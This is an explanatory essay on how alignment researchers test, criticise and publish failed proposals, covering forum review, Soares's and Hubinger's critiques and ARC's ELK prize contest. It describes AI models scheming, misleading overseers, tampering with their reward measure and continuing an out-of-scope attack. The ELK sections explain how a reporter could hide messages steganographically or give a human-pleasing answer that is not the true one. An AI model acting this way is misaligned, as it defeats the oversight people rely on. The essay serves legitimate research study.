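# How alignment researchers vet, abandon and publish unsuccessful proposals

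## What counts as an unsuccessful alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers or users intend. The concern goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want, as Großmann recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). An alignment proposal is a suggested method for solving this problem, or a plan for finding one. One proposal in everyday use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Many other proposals have had little success, but no one has measured how many, or how often researchers wrote down what went wrong.

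Current systems still depart from what people intend. Großmann cites a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, classed the incident as misalignment. One of the AI agents involved had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but continued.

Großmann also points to a problem with the word "intend". Unless someone fixes the intention beforehand, almost any bad outcome can count as unintended afterwards. The same problem arises when judging a proposal, so success or failure has to be measured against the goal its authors set for it. A method for making a model admit uncertainty has failed if the model does not admit uncertainty, or admits it no more often than a model with a one-line instruction to do so. It has not failed just because the model still flatters its users.

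The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, up from about 300 in 2022. Its table covers teams at the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, non-profits such as Redwood Research, university groups, the British government's AI Security Institute and a few people working alone. The figures come from staff pages, LinkedIn and guesswork, and one commenter thought they were 50 to 100 per cent too low. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on a single activity, the routine adjustment of company models after their initial training. The total therefore depends a good deal on whether that work counts as alignment research.

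### Three kinds of proposal

How a proposal fails depends on how people can check it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates research that people can check with experiments or formal methods from "conceptual" research, where they have to rely on "just thinking about it". If we also separate experiments from mathematics, there are three kinds of proposal: conceptual arguments, mathematical programmes, and trained methods that people can test with experiments. A research agenda, which is years of connected work on one proposal or family of proposals, often includes more than one kind.

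A conceptual argument gives reasons why a plan should produce safe systems. One prominent plan is to hand alignment research over to AI step by step. Researchers start with an AI agent that they have good reason to think is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). That agent helps them gather evidence that the next, more capable agent is not scheming either, and the process repeats with each successor, up to systems far beyond human ability. Nobody can run a trial of the whole plan, but critics can look for a counterexample, a case in which every step goes as described and the outcome is still bad.

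Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Suppose an agent produces ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. Together they look reassuring, but all ten share an assumption about how such agents behave, and nobody has noticed. If that assumption is false, the papers can all fail together even if no individual paper contains a mistake. With invented numbers, if each paper independently had a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is one in ten.

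A counterexample like this defeats the plan as first stated but does not rule out every version of it, and Bowkis and colleagues list research that might repair the plan. Conceptual proposals can survive many objections by being patched after each one, until critics and supporters are disagreeing about whether the patched plan is still worth the effort.

Researchers in a mathematical programme try to state the problem, or part of it, precisely enough to prove things about it. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, is the idea that an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. From a person's behaviour, the system infers a reward function, a score for how much the person values each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine this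 reward function.

In this set-up, a person's policy π lists what the person does in every situation, and the reward function R captures what the person wants. A planner p, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns wants into actions, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and has to find p and R. But for any R there is a planner that fits, because a planner can output π regardless of R. Observing the person's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

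The usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) have descriptions of about equal length. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting it, or may loathe coffee and be as bad as possible at avoiding it. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and acts that way regardless.

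An impossibility proof shows failure about as clearly as anything can, but only where its assumptions hold. This one doesn't rule out methods that add an assumption about how people reason, and its argument about simplicity holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, a term with no agreed definition. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed such theorems and found that some were too specific, or relied too heavily on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

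A mathematical programme can also stall. Arb Research describes one such programme, agent foundations, as an attempt to clarify and formalise notions like agency and optimisation that might be useful for aligning very powerful systems. This work has no defined endpoint that a group could visibly fail to reach. The theorems may all be correct without anyone ever connecting them to real systems, and there is no particular date at which that counts as failure.

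Trained methods are the easiest to test. In unlearning, for instance, researchers try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which takes much less compute than training a new model without it. A fair test compares the result with a simpler existing method (a baseline), such as training the model to refuse questions on the subject. If an attacker can extract the knowledge just as easily either way, unlearning is no better than the baseline, however thorough the erasure looked on its own. Google DeepMind researchers published negative results in 2025 for sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a model.

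The value of such a comparison depends on its baseline. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the research team compared AI systems with 28 human researchers on ten known alignment failures. Each human researcher had at least a year's experience in technical safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. This is a demanding standard, but the team concedes that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

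### Negative results, inconclusive failures and abandonment

A negative result is evidence or proof that a method does not do what its authors hoped, or does no better than a simpler one. An inconclusive failure is a project that missed its goal without showing whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Abandonment means stopping or sharply reducing work on a proposal, with or without giving a reason. A project can produce a negative result and also be abandoned, because abandonment describes what people do rather than what the evidence supports.

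Suppose a team spends a year on a method to stop a chatbot from flattering its users. The model praises bad writing in 30 per cent of test conversations before the new training and 27 per cent afterwards. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions, asking it to be frank, lowers the figure to 22 per cent.

If the team repeats the comparison on four models, gives both methods the same amount of tuning, checks that the models learned what they were trained on, and finds that the one-sentence instruction does better every time, it has a useful negative result. If the team could afford only one run and later discovered that a fifth of the training examples were mislabelled, the failure is inconclusive. The figure is still 27 per cent, but a run with correct labels might have given 10. If the lead researcher takes another job the week after the number comes in, the grant ends and the files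 stay in a private folder, the project has been abandoned. An outsider who notices only that the team has stopped reporting on the work cannot tell whether the idea failed, the experiment failed or the money ran out.

The public record does not always show whether or why a proposal failed. Arb Research moves agendas it knows to be inactive to a list called the "Graveyard", which in 2025 had two entries and gave no cause for either. The only critique it lists for unlearning, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, is about the tests. If the tests cannot distinguish success from failure, neither a good score nor a bad one shows whether unlearning worked.

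Publication bias is the tendency for successful results to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. Its effect can be severe even when everyone is honest. If twenty teams try a worthless method, and each has a one in twenty chance of getting a good result by luck, on average one will. If only that team publishes, readers will find one success and no failures, and a twenty-first team may try the method. The strength of this bias in alignment research is unknown.

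Whoever decides whether to continue with a proposal can wrongly drop one that would have proved useful (a false rejection) or keep investing in one that will not work (a false acceptance). The flattery team would make a false rejection if it gave up after the mislabelled run and the idea was in fact sound. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A funder who stops every project at the first bad result will seldom waste money for long, but will reject some good ideas. False rejections are harder to notice, because nobody goes on to do the work that would reveal the mistake. False acceptances can do harm beyond wasting research money. Bowkis and colleagues warn that developers might deploy a dangerous system in the belief that research had shown it to be safe.

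### Where the work appears

A good deal of alignment research appears on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower site for established researchers, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, which is more open. According to the Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, 50 to 100 members could post directly. Other people's submissions appeared on LessWrong immediately, but the Alignment Forum took up to three days to accept or reject them. *Welcome & FAQ!* describes immediate publication and reader ratings as a more promising way to achieve good standards than journals or conferences.

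arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before formal publication, or instead of it. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The news site 404 Media reported that arXiv blamed a flood of papers that AI had made quick to write, and that it called the change stricter enforcement of existing rules. The burden falls unevenly on alignment proposals. A team with a new experiment can still post it straight away, whereas the author of a conceptual argument may have to find referees first or use a forum.

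Machine-learning conferences referee their papers and carry more academic weight. Workshops, which are smaller meetings often held alongside a conference, can include good alignment research, but the founders of a planned Alignment journal say that workshops filter poorly for quality and that workshop papers don't count as formal publications. Companies and institutes also publish on their own sites, where they alone decide what to publish. The AI Security Institute's site has the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and a blog post, and OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model.

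Even a broad survey of these places misses some work. Arb Research gathered about 800 links for its 2025 review but used only public information and, by its own account, mostly caught work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. A reader from AE Studio also found that three of the titles the review listed for the company's research did not exist, although the links led to real work.

### Proposals about systems that do not exist yet

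Many proposals concern AI systems more capable than any available today, and no present experiment can settle whether those proposals will work. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than humans. Misbehaviour in such models is often easy to catch, because they write out their intentions in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. A more capable system might do neither, and nobody can safely test one by giving it the chance to cause serious harm. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, or the behaviour of models deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about how a more capable system would behave.

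Well-tested methods have this problem too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes its measurements as only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and does not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Debate is hard to judge from trials with today's models. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI systems argue against each other while a human judges the exchange, in the hope that, in the limit, a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. Supporters can say that a disappointing trial used debaters that were too weak, while critics can respond to a good result by saying that stronger debaters might fool the judge, and either could be right. Each new generation of models helps a little by allowing trials that were impossible before, and by 2025 Arb Research could list several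 papers on debate between language models.

A proof or counterexample can be a decisive objection to a proposal about future systems before those systems exist, although decisive support for the proposal may have to wait until they do. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann write that inverse reinforcement learning methods cannot find a person's "reasonable" reward function from behaviour alone "no matter how powerful they become".

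Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging, and that progress there will help with the remaining conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, and physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Scientists usually recover from such errors by trying again, but with a dangerous enough system the first error might be catastrophic. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for methods that target faults current models already show, but less so for claims about far more capable systems, where nobody may be able to tell for years whether a proposal has failed.

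## How does criticism on forums work, and what does it miss?

When no experiment can show whether a proposal will work, researchers depend on each other's objections. They can post these publicly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum within hours, without waiting for a referee. Whether anyone does depends partly on the sites' rules and partly on who is reading.

### From first draft to promotion

According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a member of the site's team checks every new user's first post or comment, including any alignment proposal, before it goes live. The team publishes what it rejects, usually with a reason, so anyone can check whether good ideas are among the rejects.

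LessWrong checks how people argue and whether they wrote the text themselves, as well as the idea. It asks commenters to give their reasoning and say what would change their minds, and moderators may tell people to post elsewhere if a comment ignores background that the original post assumes. It also bars first-time writers from submitting any text written by AI, and enforces the rule with a commercial detector, Pangram. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, reports running the detector on samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users for each year. It flagged 74 per cent of the new users' posts in 2026, up from 16 per cent in 2024, while the figure for established users rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

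False alarms look rare, since Pangram flagged none of 1,226 passages from before 2020. But a flag only indicates how someone produced the text, not whether the idea is sound, so a newcomer who uses a chatbot to write up a sound idea may fail the check.

Once a user has been approved, their posts normally appear immediately, although in 2026 LessWrong extended its automatic checks for AI text to approved users. Readers then comment and vote. The votes add up to a score called karma, which LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separately.

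A LessWrong post can next be promoted to the AI Alignment Forum. Under rules the forum published in August 2021, any member or administrator can promote a post, and its author can then answer comments there. If several members are already discussing a post on LessWrong, the administrators take that as a sign that it belongs on the narrower site. When the forum rejects a direct submission from a non-member, the author receives at least a one-sentence explanation.

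Forum membership is hard to get. An offer usually comes only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, and working professionally on alignment is not enough. A remark beneath the rules says the aim is a place where researchers can trust that everything is worth reading, even if that means some false rejections.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, who applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. A post on the forum listed the student's profile, but the student could not answer comments on it. In the same discussion, the forum's team explained that the moderator had not wanted to decide alone and that the request had come through a side channel instead of the usual process. People in this position can now submit directly to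 the forum, though this does not make them members.

### The annual review

Most forum discussion happens soon after a post appears, when its flaws may not yet be visible. LessWrong therefore reviews the previous year's posts each winter. As LessWrong describes the current process, users spend two weeks nominating posts, and any post with two preliminary votes advances to four weeks of discussion. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final two weeks of voting.

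Voters in the final round spend points. In the 2023 review, according to LessWrong, a vote of strength 1 used 1 point, a vote of strength 4 used 10 and a vote of strength 9 used 45. These figures fit the formula n(n+1)/2, where n is the strength of the vote, so each extra unit of strength takes more points than the one before. A voter with 45 points could give one post a vote of strength 9 or give 45 posts a vote of strength 1, so expressing a strong preference means giving up a lot of influence over other posts.

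LessWrong's *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, the latest results, published in February 2026, counted 4,826 posts from 2024 on all topics, of which 671 were nominated. Only 196, or 4 per cent of the total, ended up with both a written review and a positive vote total, and the site chose the top 50 for permanent display. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The organisers gave more weight to votes from users with more karma, so the review partly reflects the judgement of people whose own posts have been popular.

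The review can improve a proposal or an argument. During the review of 2019 posts, Alex Turner rewrote *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*, a mathematical argument that AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. But an author who posted in January 2024 waited about two years for the result, and by then a research team might have finished or abandoned the project.

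The review is also a poor way of finding out which proposals have failed. Voters choose the most valuable posts, so a proposal that turned out to be wrong will usually receive no nominations, as will a good proposal that nobody remembers. The results don't show which explanation applies to the 4,155 posts from 2024 that lacked enough support to go forward. In January 2023, a post on LessWrong asked users to review alignment posts as a step towards "a proper AI Alignment review", but the 2024 review still put alignment posts in the same contest as everything else on the site.

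### Longer critiques

Some critics write whole posts instead of comments. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building powerful and beneficial AI, and judged each on the same four criteria. Under one of them, Microscope AI, developers would train a model to understand vast amounts of data but never let it act in the world. People would study the model's internals to learn what it had worked out, then use that knowledge themselves. The table applies Hubinger's criteria to this proposal.

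| Criterion | Question | Microscope AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If training produced the best possible behaviour by its own measure, would people want that behaviour? | Probably, if the measure rewards only accurate prediction and the model has no way to act. |
| Inner alignment | Will the model that training actually produces be aligned? | Uncertain. A model that acquired a goal of its own might mislead the people studying it. |
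| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead use the method and keep some of that lead? | Perhaps. Training may cost about as much as for any large predictive model, but the team also needs very good tools for looking inside it. |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system perform well compared with the alternatives? | Doubtful for many uses. People have to carry out every action, which is slow if a rival's AI can act by itself. |

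Judging Microscope AI on separate criteria makes disagreements about it more specific. Two people can agree that it is fairly safe and still disagree about whether any company would choose it over an AI that can run a factory. Commenters can also criticise the criteria themselves. One objected to judging outer alignment by an AI's best possible behaviour, because for almost any measure that behaviour is arguably to tamper with the measure and give itself a perfect score. Nearly every proposal fails by that standard, for a reason that may not matter in practice.

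In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, went through the plans of named researchers and argued that most of the plans avoid the hardest part of the problem, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will improve rapidly across many domains, including ones it never met in training, and that its good behaviour will carry over less well than its abilities. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

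Soares therefore wants each plan to explain how a system's goals would survive the turn. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares agrees this would be useful, but he sees no reason why truthfulness would survive better than any other trait. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed even at making diamonds, and "diamond" is much easier to define than "truth".

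Soares objects in more detail to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a plan in which developers train a second system alongside the main one to report what the main one knows, including any thought of deceiving people. After the turn, he argues, the main system may think in concepts that the second cannot interpret. If the second system does keep up, it must have become extremely capable itself, and developers then have to find a way to keep it honest.

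Soares wrote the researchers' replies himself, as imaginary dialogues, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans. In one, a character standing in for Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah, two less pessimistic researchers, calls him overconfident. The character argues that natural selection involved no attempt to make humans care about leaving descendants, so a little deliberate effort during training might be enough to prevent the problem. Soares answers that the clever ideas he has seen would fail. An imaginary Vivek Hebbar argues that each step of training shapes both what the system values and how it achieves those things. Soares replies that much of a system's ability will come from outside training, in the same way that much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes.

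The main crux, which appears in this last exchange, is whether a system gets most of its abilities from training or picks them up by itself. If most come from training, developers have repeated chances to correct the system's goals as it improves, and both Hebbar's argument and ELK look much stronger. Otherwise, Soares's objection is serious. He offers an analogy but no measurement to show that systems pick up most abilities by themselves, and the people he names might have defended the opposing view better than his imaginary versions of them do.

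Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, asked Soares why he credited John Wentworth, but not Eric Drexler, with attacking the central problem. Wentworth hoped to find a common format for concepts that would let people understand even an alien mind. Drexler wanted to divide the work among narrow AI services, none of which would be dangerous alone. Soares answered that Wentworth was trying to solve the problem, probably unsuccessfully, whereas Drexler was trying to avoid it. That distinction matters only to someone who already believes the problem can't be avoided. Soares's critique is best read as an argument about what researchers should work on rather than as a negative result for any of the plans.

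A third kind of critique judges an organisation. In 2023, a group of contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people trying to do the most good they can, published a long assessment of Redwood Research. Among other things, they criticised Redwood's adversarial training project, an attempt to build a classifier that would reliably catch descriptions of injury even when people tried to fool it. The critics called its failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds or even thousands of machine-learning researchers had tried and failed to build similar defences for almost a decade.

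A researcher who had advised Redwood on the follow-up work disagreed. The adviser wrote that almost any ambitious project that fails can look obviously doomed afterwards, and that people had predicted failure for many of the adviser's own most successful projects. In the adviser's view, Redwood had picked a good problem but had taken too long to notice that its methods were not working. The critics replied that they had not meant to attack the choice of problem. They still thought Redwood should have read more of the earlier research or consulted specialists, but they revised the section.

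The exchange worked well because someone with first-hand knowledge read the critique and was willing to answer it at length. It distinguished a bad idea from bad execution, which outsiders often cannot do, and it changed the published text.

### Who gets an answer

Public comment counts give only a rough idea of how often that happens. Among eight posts in LessWrong's archive from 31 December 2025, a forecast of AI progress had 34 comments and an update on a long-running research plan had 21. There were no comments on a small interpretability study of what makes language models break off conversations, or on a post about what happens when AI takes people's jobs. Eight posts from a holiday are a tiny sample. The counts also don't show how many comments came from experts, or whether they arrived within a day or a month.

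Criticism can be very popular on LessWrong. Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, an attack on an entire research agenda, was among the highest-scoring posts of 2025 in the site's archive, with 387 points and 85 comments. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* received 372 points. The site's users do reward some people for disagreeing, but Wentworth was already well known there, and his reception is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger with the same objections.

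### Newcomers and the list of bad ideas

An exchange from 2022 shows how someone with relevant knowledge can decide not to publish their criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long argument for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, published a list of his agreements and disagreements with it. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment then said they had written a similar list of disagreements and kept it private.

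Yudkowsky asked why. The student's main reason was that turning rough notes into a proper post would have taken too much work. The second was a fear that readers would see only a conceited beginner who barely understood the subject. The student was also counting on someone more established to write a better reply, and worried about sounding angry.

Christiano did write that reply, and it made many of the same points, so most of the criticism was not lost. But the student had some points that Christiano had not made. One was that companies may have to solve certain alignment problems early for commercial reasons, since nobody can deploy an AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. The student might never have published that argument if Christiano had not replied first.

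Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky's manner. One told him that many readers would conclude from his posts that they should stop proposing plans, even if they thought they had a solution. Yudkowsky wrote that people who think they have solutions should talk. Turner advised readers to ignore what Yudkowsky might think of them and ask whether his claims were correct, though he agreed that the incentives around disagreeing with him were bad. These accounts all come from people who did eventually speak up, so they establish that the deterrent exists but not how many others stayed silent or whether their ideas were any good.

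*We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* argues that many newcomers repeat rejected proposals, while others assume their new idea must be an old one and never share it. A public list of failed proposals, with the reasons for each failure, might help both groups.

The post also proposes that an AI treat humans as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it, a version of the Golden Rule. One commenter suggested that the author try to break the idea and said people should spend at least five minutes thinking about why their proposals might fail. The author found the remark a bit rude but did identify a problem. The AI would already have to be as intelligent as a more powerful agent to know how that agent would think. Another reader then mentioned that they had posted a "Golden AI Rule" a few days earlier, the kind of duplication the author had complained about.

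The most serious objection in the discussion was that people with bad ideas usually do not understand the problem well enough to know what a solution would look like. The commenter argued that they need to learn more, and that sharing more "uninformed guesses" will not help them. For example, the Golden Rule proposal does not explain how to give an AI any particular value. Someone else replied that a list of bad or incomplete solutions could teach people about these difficulties. In a further comment, someone suggested that the valuable part was a focused explanation of why an idea fails, not a bare list.

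The list could be useful even if every idea on it were hopeless. An expert could write an entry in a few minutes explaining why the Golden Rule proposal fails, which would spare the next person from starting at the beginning. So the objection that a beginner's guess will seldom solve alignment, though probably right, is not a strong argument against the list. It is less clear who would maintain it. The team behind Stampy, a project that answers questions about AI safety, replied with an offer to host a database of ideas, and perhaps hold an event for presenting them, once it had enough volunteers to sort through submissions.

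## What happens when researchers set out to break a proposal?

Criticism on a forum depends on who happens to read a post and has time to answer it. In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on alignment theory, took a more deliberate approach by offering prizes for proposals and looking for cases in which they would fail. This is red-teaming applied to a proposal rather than a finished model.

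The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. Soares criticised this plan later the same year.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault to explain the problem. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

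Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the room with the diamond still in it. The predicted video would look normal, but the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere in order to predict that the camera would still show a diamond.

The natural remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions in plain language using what the predictor has computed. Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened to the diamond, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

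Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The person is right in the easy cases used for training, so both reporters give the same answers there. When a thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel any of the easy cases, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

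### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a training strategy that reliably produces the translator, and describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder explains which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one it might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new world; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

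The breaker must present a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. These requirements keep borderline cases and disputes about what "knowing" means out of the game.

In one exchange from the report, the builder proposes penalising complicated reporters, because a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. The breaker responds by imagining a predictor so large that the dictionary becomes more complicated than the model of human reasoning, so the penalty would favour the simulator.

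The builder can try penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalise a simulator, which works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, but not a dictionary, which fits only one. The breaker can respond with a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to a particular predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't. This simulator escapes the penalty because it works with only one predictor. The check can be simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of very many atoms obeying a few physical laws would.

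A breaker's story about how a proposal would fail can itself contain a contradiction. In *My research methodology*, an earlier account of the same approach, Christiano describes rejecting a proposal because an AI might model the world atom by atom and never form the concepts that people care about. He then noticed that such an AI would have to simulate its own computer in full detail, which is impossible. A less extreme version of the story avoided the contradiction, so the proposal still failed.

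### The contest

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC listed nine features of a difficult world, drawn from the counterexamples it already had. Entrants had to offer a strategy that would work in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that would force the breaker to add something new, and $50,000 for one ARC had not considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

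*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

ARC received 197 proposals in all. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was therefore about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

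ARC was paying a lot of money for work on unsolved problems partly to find people. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a search for potential recruits to ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu. ARC wanted entrants to understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it rewarded some good ideas it had already had.

### One strategy and its counterexamples

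The most popular of the prize-winning strategies grew out of a simpler one, in which a builder rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The reasoning is that when a thief has fooled the camera, only the translator's answers depend on what really happened. A simulator can get round this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video, which makes its answers vary a great deal without making them any more honest.

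Entrants therefore proposed training a second AI on some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. A translator's answers should help because they describe what the predictor has represented, while random stories should not, as long as the second AI has too little computing power to work backwards from them.

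The breaker's first reply is steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Suppose the reporter can phrase "Yes, the diamond is there" in eight ways. A plain yes or no carries at most one bit of information, but the choice of phrasing adds three more, since 2³ = 8. Thirty such answers could pass 90 extra bits to the second AI, and each would still be what a fooled human would say. ARC thought such channels would exist in practically any world, so a proposal that steganography could break earned only an honourable mention.

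Many entrants had blocked these channels. Some removed the wording or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Others required the reporter's answers to be consistent with each other, so that it could not invent each one separately whenever people were unsure.

The breaker now needs a code in which each symbol is a whole story. Many possible worlds fit the same video, so the reporter can send its message by choosing which one to describe. It might use facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can avoid questions about the moon, but not about everything the video leaves open. If tampering is possible, the video leaves a great deal open, including whether anyone has tampered. The reporter can then use its answer to that question, the one people most need answered, as part of the code.

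ARC did not show that a reporter could find and use such a code with a realistic amount of computation, and said that this might be impossible. Its counterexample is a world where a reporter can do this. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

A prize therefore meant that ARC's existing counterexamples could not break a strategy and that the breaker had needed a new one, not that the strategy worked. The lack of a prize was also weak evidence about a submission's merit, because ARC gave none to some submissions it found interesting. ARC also admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct its mistakes.

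Other strategies met quite different objections.

| Strategy | Why it might favour the translator | A world in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly | If a thief gets a little faster each time, the simulator's answer flips as soon as the camera misses the theft. The translator's does not. | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so a tiny change such as adding "not" reverses the meaning. |
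| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter has too little detail left to work out what a human would believe. | The compressor works out what a human would believe and keeps only that. |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter needs only a small update at each step. | The predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting, and simulating a human is easier than learning to translate it. |
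| Let the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The predictor gets useful help only if it describes the situation honestly. | The reporter describes a fictional room with a computer in it, and the helper spends its time working out what that computer will do. |

### A public record of failures

ARC published these strategies with the objections to them, grouped into families that cover about 90 per cent of the submissions. It had already done this on a smaller scale in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which restates ideas from four outside researchers and gives one or two counterexamples to each. ARC also added counterexamples from its early exchanges to the contest rules, so later entrants had to address them. It had thus produced something like the proposed list of bad alignment solutions for this one problem.

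Even strong entrants often proposed similar strategies. ARC listed 18 people under the strategy of making the reporter useful to another AI, and wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Publication also helped people share credit. In a comment on the forum announcement of the first-round winners, an earlier prize recipient estimated that they would have been about half as likely to have their idea without reading a comment by Scott Viteri, and so had suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. They looked forward to the new proposals and counterexamples being published so that everyone could build on them.

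The record is incomplete because ARC did not post all the individual submissions, though it encouraged entrants to post their own. ARC also both tried to break the proposals and judged them, so a reader who has only the summary of a family of proposals cannot check whether ARC understood a particular entry. It judged the proposals on paper. ARC's goal was a strategy that works in every plausible world, so each successful counterexample is a negative result by that standard, but for someone who only wants to make next year's models more honest, it is a warning about what might go wrong.

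### The worst-case standard

ARC rejects a strategy once it can describe a plausible world in which the strategy fails, even if that world is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues argue that being this strict is safer because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They would rather have a method that works whatever the model learns and however large it becomes.

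Researchers also have practical reasons to test proposals on paper. They can test many strategies in the time it would take to build and run one. They can also use very simple imaginary cases, because a strategy for the worst case has to handle those too, and can examine problems that today's models are too weak to show. In December 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. ARC continued to work on ELK, partly through a later paper on formalising the presumption of independence.

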